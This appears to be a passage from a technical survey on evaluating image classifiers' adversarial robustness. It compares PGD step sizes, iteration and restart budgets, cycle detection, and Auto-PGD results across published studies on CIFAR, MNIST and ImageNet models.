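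Croce and Hein examined that network more closely in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2020), which introduced FAB, an attack with no step size to choose. Under PGD, the network's robust accuracy was 90.2% with steps of either ε/10 or ε/2. When they divided the network's logits by a million, which changes none of its predictions, robust accuracy fell to 12.9% with steps of ε/10 and 2.5% with steps of ε/2. The original logits were so large that the computer rounded the gradient to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD didn't change the input, whatever its step size. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients don't lead an attack to adversarial inputs that exist.

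The step size starts to matter once the gradient is usable again. On another CIFAR-10 model in the AutoAttack experiments, PGD with the cross-entropy loss gave 78.94% at all three step sizes. With a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, it gave 57.45% for ε/10, 51.99% for ε/4 and 44.62% for 2ε. So if the step size makes no difference, an evaluator should check that the attack is changing the image before concluding that the choice is unimportant.

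### Why l2 attacks are less sensitive

Croce and Hein ran the same comparison on six models trained to resist l2 attacks. With plain PGD and the cross-entropy loss, each model's robust accuracy varied by at most 0.3 points across the three step sizes. On an ImageNet model with a budget of 3, for example, robust accuracy was 31.9% with ε/10 and 31.6% with both ε/4 and 2ε.

The shape of the ball probably explains part of this. If the loss is highest somewhere on the surface of an l2 ball, the gradient at that point points straight outwards, so projection brings a step of any length back to the same place, leaving aside the valid range of colour values. Under l∞, the best position for a colour value can be inside the box. The gradient then has opposite signs on either side of that position, and a long sign step moves the value from one edge of the box to the other.

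All six models were trained for l2 robustness, which tends to keep the loss smooth. An unusual l2 defence could well be more sensitive to the step size.

### Rules in common use

Many evaluators set the step size to a fixed fraction of the budget. Mądry and colleagues used steps of two pixel levels on CIFAR-10, which is ε/4. *Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) uses ε/4 with 40 iterations for its l∞ attack and ε/5 with 100 iterations for its l2 attack. Other evaluators base the step size on the number of iterations n, using α = kε/n for some constant k. Rajhans and Khawarev recommend this rule with k = 1. The table shows the maximum distance an attack can travel under each rule.

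| Rule | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps | Steps needed to cross the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε/10 | ε | 4ε | 10ε | 20 |
| ε/4 | 2.5ε | 10ε | 25ε | 8 |
| ε/n | ε | ε | ε | cannot cross it |
| 2.5ε/n | 2.5ε | 2.5ε | 2.5ε | 80% of the run |

A step size set to a fixed fraction of ε is safe if the run is long enough, but ε/10 is a poor choice for a ten-step attack from a random start. A step size of kε/n, where n is the number of steps, works for a run of any length if k is at least 2. With k = 2.5, a value that has to cross the whole box still has a fifth of its steps left for corrections.

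The disadvantage of kε/n is that the step shrinks as the run gets longer. If an evaluator goes from 10 steps to 100 and robust accuracy falls, either the extra steps or the finer ones could be responsible. If it doesn't fall, the shorter steps may have cancelled out the benefit of the longer run. A fixed fraction of ε keeps the step size constant, which makes it the better rule for checking whether an attack has had enough iterations.

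The most systematic comparison of step sizes set as fixed fractions of ε is in the appendix of the FAB paper. Croce and Hein needed a fair PGD baseline for their new attack, so they tried steps of ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/75 over 150 iterations. Even steps of ε/75 can cover 2ε in total, just enough to cross the ball. The two tested three models each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, one trained normally, one adversarially under l∞ and one adversarially under l2. For each step size they plotted robust accuracy against the number of iterations, taking the best of ten runs from random starts.

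They chose ε/10 for l∞, ε/4 for l2 and ε/2 for l1 because these step sizes did best on average. For l2, ε/4 was also the best or close to the best on every model they plotted. The l1 attack takes a different kind of step that changes only the 1% of input values with the largest gradients on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, so its result doesn't carry over to other l1 attacks. The chosen step sizes are based on averages over a few small networks, and the plots concentrate on large budgets. They are sensible defaults, but they are weak evidence of what will work on a new defence.

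For l∞, the larger comparison with AutoAttack slightly favours ε/4 over ε/10. Without momentum, ε/4 gave the lower robust accuracy on 21 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, while ε/10 did so on five of the nine MNIST models. The differences are tiny, with a median of 0.12 points on the CIFAR-10 models, so for most of those models the choice hardly matters. Of the fixed-step versions, ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest robust accuracy, and its average over the 43 models was 54.84%.

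Very small steps offer little benefit, even in long runs. Croce and Hein also ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on adversarially trained models, with step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. At most step sizes, the loss levelled off after a few iterations. With the smallest steps it kept rising for longer, but the final results were no better. A single step size has to be a compromise between exploring the ball and refining a good point. Auto-PGD avoids this compromise by starting at 2ε and halving the step when progress stalls.

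### A small grid to run first

Before a full l∞ evaluation, an evaluator can compare four step sizes on 1,000 test pictures:

$$\alpha\in\{\varepsilon/10,\ \varepsilon/4,\ \varepsilon,\ 2\varepsilon\},\qquad n=100$$

Each attack should begin from the same random starting points and count as successful if the model misclassifies the image at any step. If no run stops early, the grid takes 400,000 forward and backward passes, 40% of the number needed for one 100-step attack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If the evaluator can run only ten steps, 2.5ε/n equals ε/4, and ε/10 should be left out. For an l2 budget, step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε are probably enough.

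If ε/10 or ε/4 gives the lowest accuracy and the other step sizes come within about two points of it, the model is behaving like the adversarially trained ones above, and the evaluator can use that step size for the full run. Differences of a few tenths of a point don't matter here, because one image in 1,000 is a tenth of a point. If ε/10 gives a clearly lower accuracy than the others, ε/25 is worth testing too, to see whether accuracy keeps falling.

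If 2ε gives the lowest figure by several points, or the spread is more than about four points, the evaluator shouldn't report the PGD result as the model's robustness, even at the best step size. The same applies if all four figures are nearly identical and close to clean accuracy. In that case, the evaluator should first check how many gradient entries are exactly zero. A wider search over step sizes, like the one that eventually broke logit pairing, may find more errors, but a different loss or a different kind of attack will often find them with much less computation.

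The evaluator should also combine the four runs and count a picture as robust only if it survives all of them. Suppose that, of 1,000 pictures, 480 survive the attack with step size ε/4 and 490 survive the one with 2ε, but only 455 survive both. The measured robust accuracy is then 45.5%, lower than either attack gives alone. It is legitimate to choose the step size on the test pictures here, although it would be cheating when training a model, because every error the attack finds is real. Trying more step sizes can therefore only bring the measured figure closer to the true robust accuracy.

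## Choosing the number of iterations and restarts

After choosing a step size, an evaluator must choose the number of steps per run and the number of runs per image. Adding steps or restarts can lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it, if the code counts an error found at any step of any run. Adding them also takes more computation, and eventually reveals no new errors.

Mądry and colleagues measured the effect on two adversarially trained models. The table shows their results, along with the number of gradients each attack needs for an image that the model still classifies correctly after the attack.

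| Dataset | Attack | Gradients per picture | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| MNIST | 40 steps, 1 run | 40 | 93.2% |
| MNIST | 100 steps, 1 run | 100 | 91.8% |
| MNIST | 40 steps, 20 runs | 800 | 90.4% |
| MNIST | 100 steps, 20 runs | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 steps, 1 run | 7 | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 steps, 1 run | 20 | 45.8% |

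Clean accuracy on MNIST was 98.8%, so the longest attack, which used 2,000 gradients per picture, found errors on 9.5% of the pictures, compared with 5.6% for a single 40-step run. It still missed some errors. On the public version of this model, Croce and Hein later measured 88.56% accuracy under Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, and 88.50% under the full AutoAttack.

On CIFAR-10, returns diminished quickly after 20 steps. In Croce and Hein's step-size comparison, an attack with 100 steps and five starts left 44.8% robust accuracy. This was one point lower than with 20 steps from a single start, but it took 25 times as many gradient computations.

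Other models' measured robustness falls far more when the attack runs for more steps. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 ordinary pretrained vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into features for other systems to use. They added a linear classifier to each and attacked 994 ImageNet pictures with an l2 budget of 0.25, using five restarts at each of two step sizes. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the share of correctly classified pictures that survived the attack fell from 60.1% at ten steps to 8.4% at 200. On DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer trained without labels, it fell by two percentage points. Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points.

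The ten-step survival rate gave no hint of which encoders would collapse. Its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006. A better predictor was how much the ten-step attack had already gained over a single step. Let $D_1$ and $D_{10}$ be the amounts by which one step and ten steps reduce the true class's lead over its nearest rival, and let L be the reduction that the linear approximation predicts for one step. Huang and colleagues call the following quantity drift:

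$$\rho=\frac{D_{10}-D_1}{L}$$

If L is 4, and one step reduces the lead by 3 while ten steps reduce it by 5, the drift is (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5. An encoder's median drift had a rank correlation of 0.81 with its later loss. If an evaluator could run the 200-step attack on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the highest drift would have found 11 of the 17 fragile ones, compared with five for those with the highest ten-step survival rate. This is probably because high drift means the attack gains by changing its initial direction, and ten steps leave little time to do so.

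Huang and colleagues also tested robust versions of four architectures, and their measured robustness did not drop between 10 and 200 steps. This is weak evidence that 10 steps are enough for robust models in general, because the budget was small and the true class's lead was very large compared with how much the attack could reduce it.

### Why a run starts to repeat itself

With a fixed step size, a run can visit only a limited set of points. For example, if it starts at the original image with a budget of eight levels and steps of two levels (α = ε/4), the change to each colour value can take only nine values, from −8 to 8 in steps of two. Clipping to the valid pixel range can add a few more. For a colour value of 3, downward steps end at a change of −3, and upward steps from there give changes of −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7 before the budget clips the change to 8.

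A CIFAR-10 picture therefore has roughly $9^{3072}$, or $10^{2931}$, reachable perturbations. That number is enormous but finite, so a long enough run must return to a point it has already visited. If the model and the arithmetic are deterministic, the next point depends only on the current one, and the run repeats itself from then on:

$$\delta^{s}=\delta^{t}\ \Rightarrow\ \delta^{s+k}=\delta^{t+k}\quad\text{for every } k\ge 0$$

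The counting argument does not rule out a run that goes on far longer than anyone could wait before repeating. In practice, many runs repeat within a hundred steps because they get stuck at the edge of the box.

Doldo and colleagues illustrate this with two pixels. Suppose the budget is four levels, the step is one level, and the nearest error lies just outside the right-hand edge of the box, at (5, 2.5). The attack reaches (4, 2). The gradient points right and up, so the next step goes to (5, 3), and clipping brings it back to (4, 3). Now the second pixel is too high, so the gradient points right and down. The next step goes to (5, 2), and clipping brings it back to (4, 2). The attack then alternates between these two points for as long as it runs.

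The same pattern occurs in real images. In one run on a CIFAR-10 model, Doldo and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the signs of successive gradients settled at about 0.7. For vectors of plus and minus ones, the cosine is 1 − 2f, where f is the share of entries that differ, so about 15% of the colour values changed direction at every step. The other 85% must have been at their limits, because a value that keeps moving the same way can't return to where it was two steps earlier. On the same model, one run entered a two-point cycle after 845 steps and another entered a four-point cycle after 934. They saw no cycles inside the box.

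Once an attack starts to cycle, more iterations will not find anything new, but the image may still be vulnerable. In the earlier two-pixel model, the attack alternated between two correctly classified corners when it used steps of three levels, but found an error with shorter steps.

### Stopping at the first repeat

Once a run has returned to an earlier point, further steps only revisit images the attack has already checked, so Doldo and colleagues stop the run at the first repeat. They tested this in their 1,000-step runs on the 12 leaderboard models, which started from the original image and used a step size of ε/4. Robust accuracy on every model was the same with and without cycle detection. The number of steps fell by 42% to 92% on five ImageNet models and by 46% to 96% on three CIFAR-10 models. On the four CIFAR-100 models, it fell by about 96% for two and by less than 2% for the other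 two.

These savings come almost entirely from images that survive the attack. Successful attacks took a median of three steps on 11 models and two on the other. Three steps of ε/4 change each colour value by at most three quarters of the budget, so at least half of the vulnerable images could be misclassified with a change well inside the allowed range. An undefended ImageNet model also had a median of three, so quick failures are weak evidence of how robust a model is overall.

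Without cycle detection, the attack runs all 1,000 steps on every surviving image. With it, the median number of steps for surviving images was between 33 and 88 on eight of the models, and 442 and 578 on two others. On the two CIFAR-100 models where cycle detection saved almost no steps, the median was the full 1,000. Those two models come from the same defence paper, so something in their design probably keeps the attack from settling into a cycle. An exact repeat requires every colour value to return to what it was at an earlier step, and a few gradient entries that keep changing sign irregularly are enough to prevent that.

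The number of steps saved also depends on the step limit. A 20-step attack usually ends before any cycle forms, so there are no steps to save. With a limit of 100 steps, attacks on several models still needed 20% to 60% fewer steps.

Detecting repeats adds little running time if the code avoids copying the whole perturbation from the GPU at every step. Doldo and colleagues take the perturbation's dot product with a fixed random vector and store a hash of the result. This increased the running time by 0.3% and 1.9% on the two models that rarely cycled. Two different perturbations can give the same dot product by chance, so a strict guarantee requires comparing the perturbations themselves before stopping.

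The guarantee of identical results also requires an attack without momentum, a fixed step size and a model that isn't random. With momentum, the next step depends on the previous move as well as the current picture, so the attack can reach the same picture twice and move to a different picture the second time. A step size that changes during the run can have the same effect. If the model is random, the same picture can produce a different gradient or prediction on the second visit.

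Arithmetic can also introduce randomness. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and GPUs often don't fix the order. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, found that this variation alone can change the prediction for an unaltered input near the decision boundary, sometimes only once in thousands of identical runs. They estimate that ignoring it can overstate robustness by up to 4.6%.

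Those experiments used a linear classifier and graph neural networks, but rounding could affect cycle detection in the same way. If a gradient entry is almost zero, a rounding difference can reverse its sign, and the step moves that colour value by α in the opposite direction. Exact cycle detection therefore needs deterministic GPU operations. Without them, a repeat is still a good reason to stop, but a later step might have escaped the cycle.

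### What the doubling test misses

The usual check for a sufficient number of iterations comes from Carlini and colleagues, who recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the number of iterations, on at least a few inputs, and continuing until the curve is flat. They also recommend checking that doubling the number of iterations doesn't raise the success rate. For an l∞ budget of 8/255 and a step size of 1/255, they expect white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet to converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations, but they mention one case that needed a million.

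Carlini et al. see little reason to stop at 100 steps merely to save computation, since hardly any real attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. But Croce and Hein warn against judging an attack's strength by its number of iterations, since the loss in most of their 1,000-step runs soon levelled off.

A run that has entered a cycle, or whose gradient is exactly zero, passes the doubling test even if it has missed misclassified inputs in the box. Passing can therefore show only that the run has stopped making progress.

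Doldo and colleagues' results can be used to measure what the test misses. They attacked seven CIFAR models with limits of 500 and 1,000 steps, and also with a version of the attack that has a 500-step limit and jumps to a new random point whenever it detects a cycle. The same experiment compared PGD with Auto-PGD. Each test set has 10,000 images, so a difference of 0.01 percentage points in accuracy is one image.

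| Model | Median steps before a survivor's run stopped | New errors from 1,000 steps instead of 500 | New errors from random jumps within 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 37 | 0 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 34 | 0 | 34 |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 40 | 0 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 33 | 0 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 442 | 1 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100, first rarely cycling model | 1,000 (the limit) | 9 | −1 |
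| CIFAR-100, second rarely cycling model | 1,000 (the limit) | 8 | −3 |

On the first four models, doubling the number of steps found no new errors, so the attack passed the doubling test, but random jumps then found 25 to 34 more errors. On the two models that rarely cycled, the extra steps found a few errors and the jumps found none. The negative entries are small enough to be chance. All these differences are below half a percentage point, so the errors missed by the doubling test had little effect on measured robustness here. On a model with a less regular loss, the test can miss a much larger error.

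Testing only a few images is also risky, because some need more steps than others. In a further test on five encoders, Huang and colleagues extended the attack from 200 steps to 500. Among the images that had survived 200 steps, the extra steps broke none of the 478 with a nearly linear loss and little drift. They broke 28% of the 283 for which a single step had fallen well short of the linear prediction and the multi-step attack had gained a lot. An evaluator who checked only images of the first kind would conclude that 200 steps were enough.

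### Dividing the computation between steps and restarts

A restart begins a new path that may reach a different local maximum of the loss, whereas extra steps continue the same path. Restarts are useful only if their starting points differ, since a second deterministic run from the original image would repeat the first. Croce and Hein report in their FAB attack paper that restarts help most attacks, especially against models trained for robustness.

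If a run of T steps has probability $q_T$ of making the model misclassify a given picture, R independent runs all fail with probability $(1-q_T)^R$. With q = 0.1, ten runs all fail 35% of the time and 20 runs 12% of the time, and it takes 44 runs to get below 1%. Carlini and colleagues report that earlier work found at least ten random starts effective. Ten is a reasonable default, but it would often miss errors that only one run in 50 finds, and attacking at least one published model has taken 10,000 restarts.

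With a total of B gradient computations, the evaluator can do B/T runs of T steps each, so the chance that they all fail is $(1-q_T)^{B/T}$, where $q_T$ is the chance that one run succeeds. Suppose B is 1,000, and a run on a hard image succeeds with probability 5% after 20 steps and 15% after 100. Fifty 20-step runs all fail 8% of the time, and ten 100-step runs all fail 20% of the time. If most runs have begun to cycle by step 100, a single 1,000-step run still succeeds only about 15% of the time. But if a 20-step run succeeded only 1% of the time, fifty of them would all fail 61% of the time, and the 100-step runs would be much better. When the probabilities are small, runs that are five times longer are better only if each is more than about five times as likely to succeed.

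Mądry and colleagues' MNIST results don't show how best to divide a fixed number of gradient computations between iterations and restarts, because each of their attacks used a different number. Twenty runs of 40 steps made a stronger attack than one run of 100 steps, but used eight times as many gradients.

Jumping at each detected cycle avoids having to choose a run length in advance. On the four models that cycled early, this took 11 to 14 times as many steps on surviving pictures as stopping at a cycle, but no more than an ordinary 500-step attack. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) proposes a substitute that needs less computation, a single run with a random step size. It reports better results than classical PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with no extra computation. Random step sizes make exact cycles unlikely, which may partly explain the improvement.

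If the code has no cycle detection, an evaluator can start with one 100-step run on every image, then run restarts in batches of ten on the images that the model still classifies correctly. Each batch takes less compute than the one before because fewer images remain. If a batch still finds a noticeable number of new errors, the remaining images need another. A 1,000-step run on a few hundred of the remaining images checks whether 100 steps were enough.

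### The cost for 10,000 pictures

Each step needs one forward pass and one backward pass through the model. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) estimate in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* that 20 to 100 steps take roughly 40 to 200 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction. The table below gives the totals for 10,000 images without early stopping. Its last column gives the number of CIFAR-10 training epochs that would need the same number of gradients.

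| Attack | Gradients | Model passes | Equivalent training epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, 1 run | 200,000 | 400,000 | 4 |
| 100 steps, 1 run | 1 million | 2 million | 20 |
| 100 steps, 10 runs | 10 million | 20 million | 200 |
| 1,000 steps, 1 run | 10 million | 20 million | 200 |
| 100 steps, 20 runs | 20 million | 40 million | 400 |
| 1,000 steps, 10 runs | 100 million | 200 million | 2,000 |

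An attack can take far fewer gradients than its step count implies. In Doldo and colleagues' tests on a ResNet-18 model, a 1,000-step attack nominally takes 10 million gradients. Skipping pictures the model already gets wrong, and stopping at the first error on the others, reduces this to 5.97 million. Cycle detection reduces it to 0.22 million, or about 22 gradients per picture. Before cycle detection, pictures that survive the attack account for 99.9% of the gradients, so a more robust model takes longer to evaluate.

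For large models, these differences in compute time determine which evaluations people run. Huang and colleagues' attack on 42 encoders, using fewer than 1,000 images per encoder, took 2.15 GPU-hours with ten steps and 41.03 with 200.

Hou and colleagues reduce the computation within each step. On a CIFAR-10 network, they found that each layer's activations soon changed little from one step to the next. Their attack therefore recomputes a layer only when its input has changed by more than a threshold, and otherwise reuses the earlier output. In adversarial training, this gave comparable results with 30% of the original computation. However, reusing old outputs makes the gradient approximate, so the attack can give a different robust accuracy from ordinary PGD and is better suited to training than to a final evaluation.

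### Following each picture through the attack

Robust accuracy measures only whether an image is still classified correctly after an attack. In August 2026, Durgule published a study of what happens during the attack, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing in ten classes, and a network with two convolutional layers. One model was trained normally, and two were trained adversarially with l∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of size ε/4 and three restarts.

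| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule then ran the attack once from a random start on each of 3,000 correctly classified images per model, and recorded the loss, the prediction and the cosine similarity between successive gradients at every step.

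The two adversarially trained models had similar loss curves under attacks at ε = 0.1, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. One would expect this, because their robust accuracies at that ε differ by only 2.3 points. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably show how robust a model is, because the models' robust accuracies differ by 60 points at ε = 0.2. Testing that claim properly would require comparing the loss curves at ε = 0.2.

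At the first step, the average gradient cosine similarity was 0.76 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the model trained at 0.2, although the second model was at least as robust at both budgets. A gradient that turns a lot early in the attack is therefore not a reliable sign of a weak model, but it does mean that the attack needs enough steps to follow the turns.

Durgule found that the step at which each image is first misclassified separated the models best. This measure is closely related to robust accuracy because images that are never misclassified make up a large part of the distribution. Based on the accuracies in the table, about 85% and 89% of the correctly classified images remain correctly classified through all three runs at ε = 0.1 on the two adversarially trained models.

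The average loss in the study levelled off before step 20. Durgule takes this as a sign that 20 steps were enough, but the loss also levels off when runs are cycling. The study covers one dataset and one small network, and Durgule suggests adding AutoAttack.

The step at which the model first misclassifies each image is worth recording because it takes no extra computation and helps to set the number of iterations. If new images are still being misclassified in the last few steps of a 100-step run, the run is too short. If nearly all first misclassifications occur in the first ten steps and none after step 50, the evaluator can shorten the runs and use the saved computation for restarts.

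## Attacks that adjust their own step size

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that evaluators don't have to choose a step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when the loss isn't rising often enough. The evaluator still chooses the loss and the number of iterations and restarts. Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, as in ordinary PGD.

Researchers currently use both fixed and adaptive steps. In August 2026, Durgule described a fixed step of ε/4 as consistent with common evaluation protocols. A month later, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* used RobustBench, whose standard test includes Auto-PGD.

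### A run of Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD computes an ordinary PGD step and then adds momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next one. With $\alpha_t$ as the current step size, the l∞ update is

$$z^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha_t\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big)$$

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+0.75\,(z^{t+1}-x^t)+0.25\,(x^t-x^{t-1})\big)$$

Here z is the point that ordinary PGD would move to. Suppose the budget is eight levels, the step is 16 levels, and the change to one colour value has just gone from +2 to +8 when its gradient turns negative. Ordinary PGD would send it to −8, the opposite edge. Auto-PGD moves it by 0.75 × (−16) + 0.25 × 6 = −10.5, so it lands at −2.5, inside the box. Because the early steps are so long, Croce and Hein added momentum to keep some of the search's previous direction. The first step has no previous move, so it is an ordinary PGD step.

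The attack reviews its step size at checkpoints, whose positions depend on the total number of iterations N. The first comes after 22% of the run. Each later gap is shorter than the one before by 3% of the run, down to a minimum of 6%. With $d_j$ as the length of gap j, measured as a fraction of the run, checkpoint j is at step

$$w_j=\lceil N(d_1+\dots+d_j)\rceil,\qquad d_1=0.22,\quad d_{j+1}=\max(0.06,\ d_j-0.03)$$

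The brackets mean rounding up. For 100 iterations, the checkpoints are at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

At a checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

- The loss rose on fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
- The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the attack did not halve the step there.

After halving the step size, the attack continues from the point with the highest loss so far. If neither condition holds, it continues from its current point with the same step size.

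| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Rises needed to avoid halving | Step size afterwards, if halved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | ε |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | ε/2 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | ε/4 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | ε/8 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | ε/16 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | ε/32 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | ε/64 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | ε/128 |

An invented run with a budget of eight levels starts with steps of 16 levels, twice the budget. By step 22, the loss has risen on 13 steps and peaked at 0.41, at step 15. Because 13 is fewer than the required 17, the attack halves the step to eight levels and returns to the image from step 15. Over the next 19 steps, the loss rises 16 times and reaches a new best of 0.58 at step 40, so at step 41 the attack keeps the eight-level step and continues from the current image.

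The best-loss condition is useful when a run enters a cycle. Suppose that from step 41 the loss repeats the values 0.50, 0.53, 0.55 and 0.57. It rises on three steps out of four, so by step 57 it has risen on 12 of 16, exactly 75%. A rule that only counted rises would leave the step size unchanged. But the best loss is still 0.58, so the attack halves the step size to four levels and returns to the picture from step 40.

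As with ordinary PGD, the code should also save any misclassified picture the attack produces, since the picture with the highest loss isn't always misclassified.

The checkpoints depend on N, so a 1,000-iteration Auto-PGD run keeps its first step size until at least step 220, and its first 100 steps can differ from those of a 100-iteration run. In Croce and Hein's tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, the loss rose more slowly in longer runs but ended higher. A longer run can still miss an error that a shorter one found, so the usual guarantee that more iterations can't raise measured robust accuracy doesn't apply. An evaluator who tries both lengths should combine the successes from both runs.

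### The gain on 43 models

Croce and Hein tested Auto-PGD on the same 43 l∞ models they had used to compare fixed step sizes, again with 100 iterations and five restarts. They compared it with six fixed-step versions of PGD, using steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 30 models and tied it on two. The models' robust accuracy averaged 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under PGD with a step of ε/4 and momentum, the strongest fixed setting overall.

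Auto-PGD's advantage on a typical model was small. It lowered robust accuracy by a median of 0.13 percentage points, and at most 1.9, compared with the best fixed version for each model. Running all six fixed versions and taking the lowest robust accuracy for each model would have given an average of about 53.6%, slightly lower than Auto-PGD's, but with six times the computation. The main benefit of Auto-PGD is that it gets close to a tuned result without tuning.

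Auto-PGD lost on 11 models, by less than 0.1 points on five and by 2.2 to 6.8 points on the other six. Steps of 2ε without momentum did best on all six. Croce and Hein think huge steps work on such defences because they act as a random search, which Auto-PGD stops doing as it shortens its steps.

Their own figures suggest that momentum explains more of the shortfall than the shrinking steps do. Five of the six models are CIFAR-10 models, and the table gives their robust accuracy in percent.

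| Training method | 2ε | 2ε with momentum | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 57.31 | 61.15 | 62.03 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 62.52 | 68.88 | 69.36 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 51.29 | 54.17 | 54.80 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, one model | 54.96 | 56.89 | 57.19 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, another model | 61.03 | 67.71 | 67.77 |

For five of the six models, adding momentum to steps of 2ε, without ever shortening them, produces at least 80% of the gap between plain 2ε steps and Auto-PGD. For the sixth, trained on MNIST, momentum raised the measured robust accuracy only from 20.23% to 20.43%, while Auto-PGD gave 23.83%, so shortening the steps or returning to the best point probably weakened the attack. For a new defence, a run with plain 2ε steps is a useful supplement to Auto-PGD.

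### The 2025 challenge

Doldo and colleagues reported the opposite in 2025, finding that PGD with a fixed step is often the stronger attack. They ran AutoAttack's code for Auto-PGD on the same seven CIFAR models where they tested random jumps, using the cross-entropy loss and 500 iterations per image, split across five random starts. Their PGD took steps of ε/4 and was also limited to 500 iterations. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

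| Model | Auto-PGD | Fixed step | Fixed step with jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 69.35 | 62.02 | 61.92 |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 70.09 | 59.05 | 58.78 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 58.38 | 59.61 | 59.34 |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 38.46 | 38.93 | 38.68 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 48.41 | 48.19 | 47.85 |
| CIFAR-100, first rarely cycling model | 56.48 | 45.02 | 45.03 |
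| CIFAR-100, second rarely cycling model | 51.01 | 40.30 | 40.33 |

The fixed step was stronger on five of the seven models, and on four of them by more than seven points.

Doldo and colleagues also argue that the original comparison wasn't completely fair to PGD. Croce and Hein gave each fixed-step attack five runs of 100 iterations, but an attack that restarted from a new point whenever it began to cycle would have been a stronger baseline.

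A baseline with jumps might have reversed some of Auto-PGD's narrowest wins. On the four models where runs cycled early, jumping lowered robust accuracy by 0.25 to 0.34 points, more than Auto-PGD's median advantage of 0.13. But the gain over the original baseline is probably smaller, because Doldo and colleagues measured the gain from jumping against a single long run, whereas the original baseline already had five separate starts.

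The Carmon model, trained with extra unlabelled images, is the only one in both comparisons. With steps of ε/4, Croce and Hein's five ordinary runs left 61.86% robust accuracy and the attack with jumps left 61.92%, so jumping did not improve the attack here. This is a weak test of the argument because runs on this model usually take hundreds of steps to cycle.

A stronger baseline can't explain the largest gaps, because it would make fixed-step PGD look better by only a few tenths of a point, and Auto-PGD did worse by 7 to 11 points on four models.

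### Conflicting figures for one model

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) provides a third set of results, also from running the official AutoAttack code on the Carmon model. The table compares the three sets for the cross-entropy loss and a budget of 8/255, with fixed steps of ε/4.

| Experiment | Fixed step | Auto-PGD |
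|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein, five runs of 100 iterations | 61.86% | 61.47% |
| Croce and Hein, one run of 100 iterations | not reported | 61.74% |
| Antoniou and colleagues, one run of 100 iterations | 62.09% | 61.74% |
| Doldo and colleagues, 500 iterations in total | 62.02% | 69.35% |

The fixed-step figures agree to within a quarter of a point. For Auto-PGD, Doldo and colleagues' figure is almost eight points higher than Croce and Hein's, although the loss, budget, number of iterations and number of restarts are the same. In Doldo and colleagues' test, 788 more images out of 10,000 survived the attack than in Croce and Hein's, and 761 more than in Antoniou and colleagues' test, which used a single run and so a fifth of the computation. Random starting points can't plausibly explain a difference that large, since going from one run to five changed Croce and Hein's figure by only 0.27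 points.

The Carmon figure of 69.35% therefore doesn't show how strong Auto-PGD is on that model. We can't tell from the published numbers what caused it, but they give no reason to doubt the fixed-step results or the savings from cycle detection, which don't depend on Auto-PGD.

RobustBench provides a rougher check on the other models. Doldo and colleagues state that their fixed-step figures are within three points of the leaderboard's on CIFAR-10 and within seven on CIFAR-100. The leaderboard figure for the CIFAR-10 XCiT-L12 model is therefore at most about 62%, so the 70.09% they report for Auto-PGD overestimates robust accuracy by at least eight points. By the same calculation, the Auto-PGD figures for the two rarely cycling CIFAR-100 models are at least 4.5 and 3.8 points too high. The true errors are probably larger, because the leaderboard's figures are usually lower than those from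 PGD alone.

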